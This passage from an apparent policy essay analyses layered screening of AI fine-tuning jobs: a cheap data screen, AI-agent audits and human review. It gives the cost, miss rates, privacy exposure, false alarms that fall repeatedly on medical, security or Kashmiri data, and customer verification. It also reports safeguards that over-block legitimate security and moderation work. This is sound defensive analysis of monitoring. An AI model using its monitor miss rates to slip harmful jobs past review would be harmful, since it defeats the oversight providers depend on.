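For the example, let the screen cost $0.10 per job, enough for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to read 200 rows of 500 tokens at Anthropic's half-price batch rate. An audit costs $6 and a review $50, as before. Suppose that the screen sends on 80% of harmful jobs and 10% of honest ones. The agent then audits 8 harmful and 999 honest jobs, and a person reviews 4.5 harmful and 10 honest ones:

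10,000 × $0.10 + 1,007 × $6 + 14.5 × $50 ≈ $7,800

That is 78 cents per submitted job, compared with $6.53 for auditing every job. Of the ten harmful jobs, the screen misses 2 and the audit misses another 3.5.

The 80% is a guess, and the system depends on it.

| First screen (harmful sent on / honest sent on) | Harmful jobs the screen lets through | Harmful jobs caught | Honest jobs reviewed | Monthly cost |
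|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, audit everything | 0 | 5.6 | 100 | $65,300 |
| 80% / 10% | 2 | 4.5 | 10 | $7,800 |
| 70% / 30% | 3 | 3.9 | 30 | $20,700 |
| 10% / 10% | 9 | 0.6 | 10 | $7,500 |

*Calculated with 56.2% detection and 1% false alarms in the audit.*

The 70% detection rate and 30% false-alarm rate roughly match those of Chen and colleagues' forecaster in *Alignment Forecasting*, although they tested it on single failure modes rather than whole jobs. A screen that flags 10% of harmful jobs and 10% of harmless ones does no better than picking jobs at random. A moderation classifier might do about as badly on Egler and colleagues' harmful jobs, because it flagged no rows in most of them.

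The good screen and the useless one cost nearly the same and send a similar number of harmless jobs to the reviewer, so a provider can't tell them apart by its budget or its complaints. The useless screen catches fewer harmful jobs, but a low count could also mean that fewer were submitted. Auditing a random 5% of the jobs that the screen lets through would cost about $2,700 a month. The audits would find a missed harmful job about once every 18 months with the good screen and about once every four months with the useless one, so the provider would need years of audits to tell which it has. Testing the screen with known harmful files is much quicker, and because a data screen doesn't need a trained model, running 100 such files through it costs $10.

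Auditing everything catches 1.1 more harmful jobs a month than the good screen and costs $57,500 more, or about $51,000 for each extra catch. A chatbot that insults people probably doesn't do much damage, but a capable model that helps with large-scale fraud or a weapon could do far more. It would make sense to audit every job on the most capable starting models and use the layers for the rest.

The assumed 1% false-alarm rate for the audit may be too low, because honest jobs that the screen flags are likely to look suspicious to the auditing agent too. If the agent wrongly flags 5% of them, a person has to review 50 honest jobs a month instead of 10, which costs an extra $2,000.

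### Delay and privacy

A simple audit delays every customer by a few minutes. At five minutes each, the 10,000 customers together wait 833 hours a month. Review delays far fewer customers, but for longer. If a reviewer takes a day to get to each flag, the 100 honest customers who were flagged wait a total of 2,400 hours. The reviews take only about 53 hours of work, a third of one full-time job, so the delay depends mostly on whether a reviewer is available when a flag arrives.

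Review also exposes customers' data. Microsoft promises customers who tune certain models that it won't use their training data to train other models except at their direction, and it lets them add their own key to the tuned model's encryption. But a reviewer can still read a medical record in a flagged file. A person opens the files of about 100 honest customers a month when the provider audits everything, compared with about 10 when it uses the good first screen. The layers therefore save money and protect privacy by limiting human review, although the first screen reads part of every file.

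A reviewer with half an hour can't read the whole file. At Anthropic's rule of thumb of 0.75 English words per token, 1.6 million tokens are about 1.2 million words, which would take 80 hours to read at 250 words a minute. In half an hour, the reviewer can look at the auditor's report, the rows it quotes and some of the tuned model's answers. Showing reviewers only these excerpts, with names removed, would protect customers without making the review much worse. But a reviewer who sees only excerpts will rarely correct an auditor that has quoted the wrong rows.

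The choice of auditor also affects privacy. Egler and colleagues used Anthropic's model to audit models trained on OpenAI's service. A provider that did this with real customers' files would be sending those files to another company, so it would need the customers' agreement or an auditor it hosts itself.

### The same customers, again and again

A 1% false-alarm rate is harder to accept because the false alarms probably fall more often on honest customers whose data covers certain subjects. Of the five harmless jobs in the reports Egler and colleagues published, the agent scored the protein, security and Kashmiri ones higher than the other two. If all 100 false alarms in the example fell on 500 such jobs, the false-alarm rate would be 20% for those customers and zero for everyone else. Because the subject of the data causes the false alarm, a customer who resubmits a corrected file is likely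 to be flagged again.

Microsoft rejected the training data for Ayala's classifier because of its violent rows, but the classifier needed those rows, and anyone training a content-moderation model would need similar ones. In medicine, the answers a customer wants can look like misinformation, as the protein model's answers did.

Security researchers face similar obstacles outside fine-tuning. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 "block a much wider range of cybersecurity tasks" than those on Sonnet 5. Companies have responded by verifying customers. Anthropic offers some models only to organisations that have passed a programme such as its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI has trusted-access models for cybersecurity and life sciences, and charges twice as much for the cybersecurity model as for GPT-6 Astra.

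A fine-tuning provider could verify customers in the same way. If one in 10,000 jobs from verified customers is harmful, a flag on one of these jobs is right 0.6% of the time, so it makes sense to set a higher cut-off for flagging them or to put them at the front of the review queue. Exempting verified customers would be a mistake, since attackers steal accounts. Verification also shifts the burden onto people who can't easily prove who they are, such as independent researchers, who may not have the documents that a hospital or a security company has.

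Verifying the customer's identity would help least with low-resource languages, where the difficulty is reading the data. A reviewer who doesn't read Kashmiri can't tell an ordinary training row from a dangerous one and would have to rely on a translation or hire a specialist. If a specialist costs $200 per flag, the provider loses money by reviewing a $120 job and has a financial reason to reject it unread. Refusing such jobs would hardly change the provider's revenue or average false-alarm rate, but speakers of the language would lose the service.

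Providers could find out whether some groups get more false alarms by measuring the rate separately for each group. To show with 95% confidence that a group's rate is below 1%, a provider needs about 300 honest jobs from that group without a false alarm. It could collect that many customer support jobs in a few weeks, but it might never receive that many jobs in Kashmiri.
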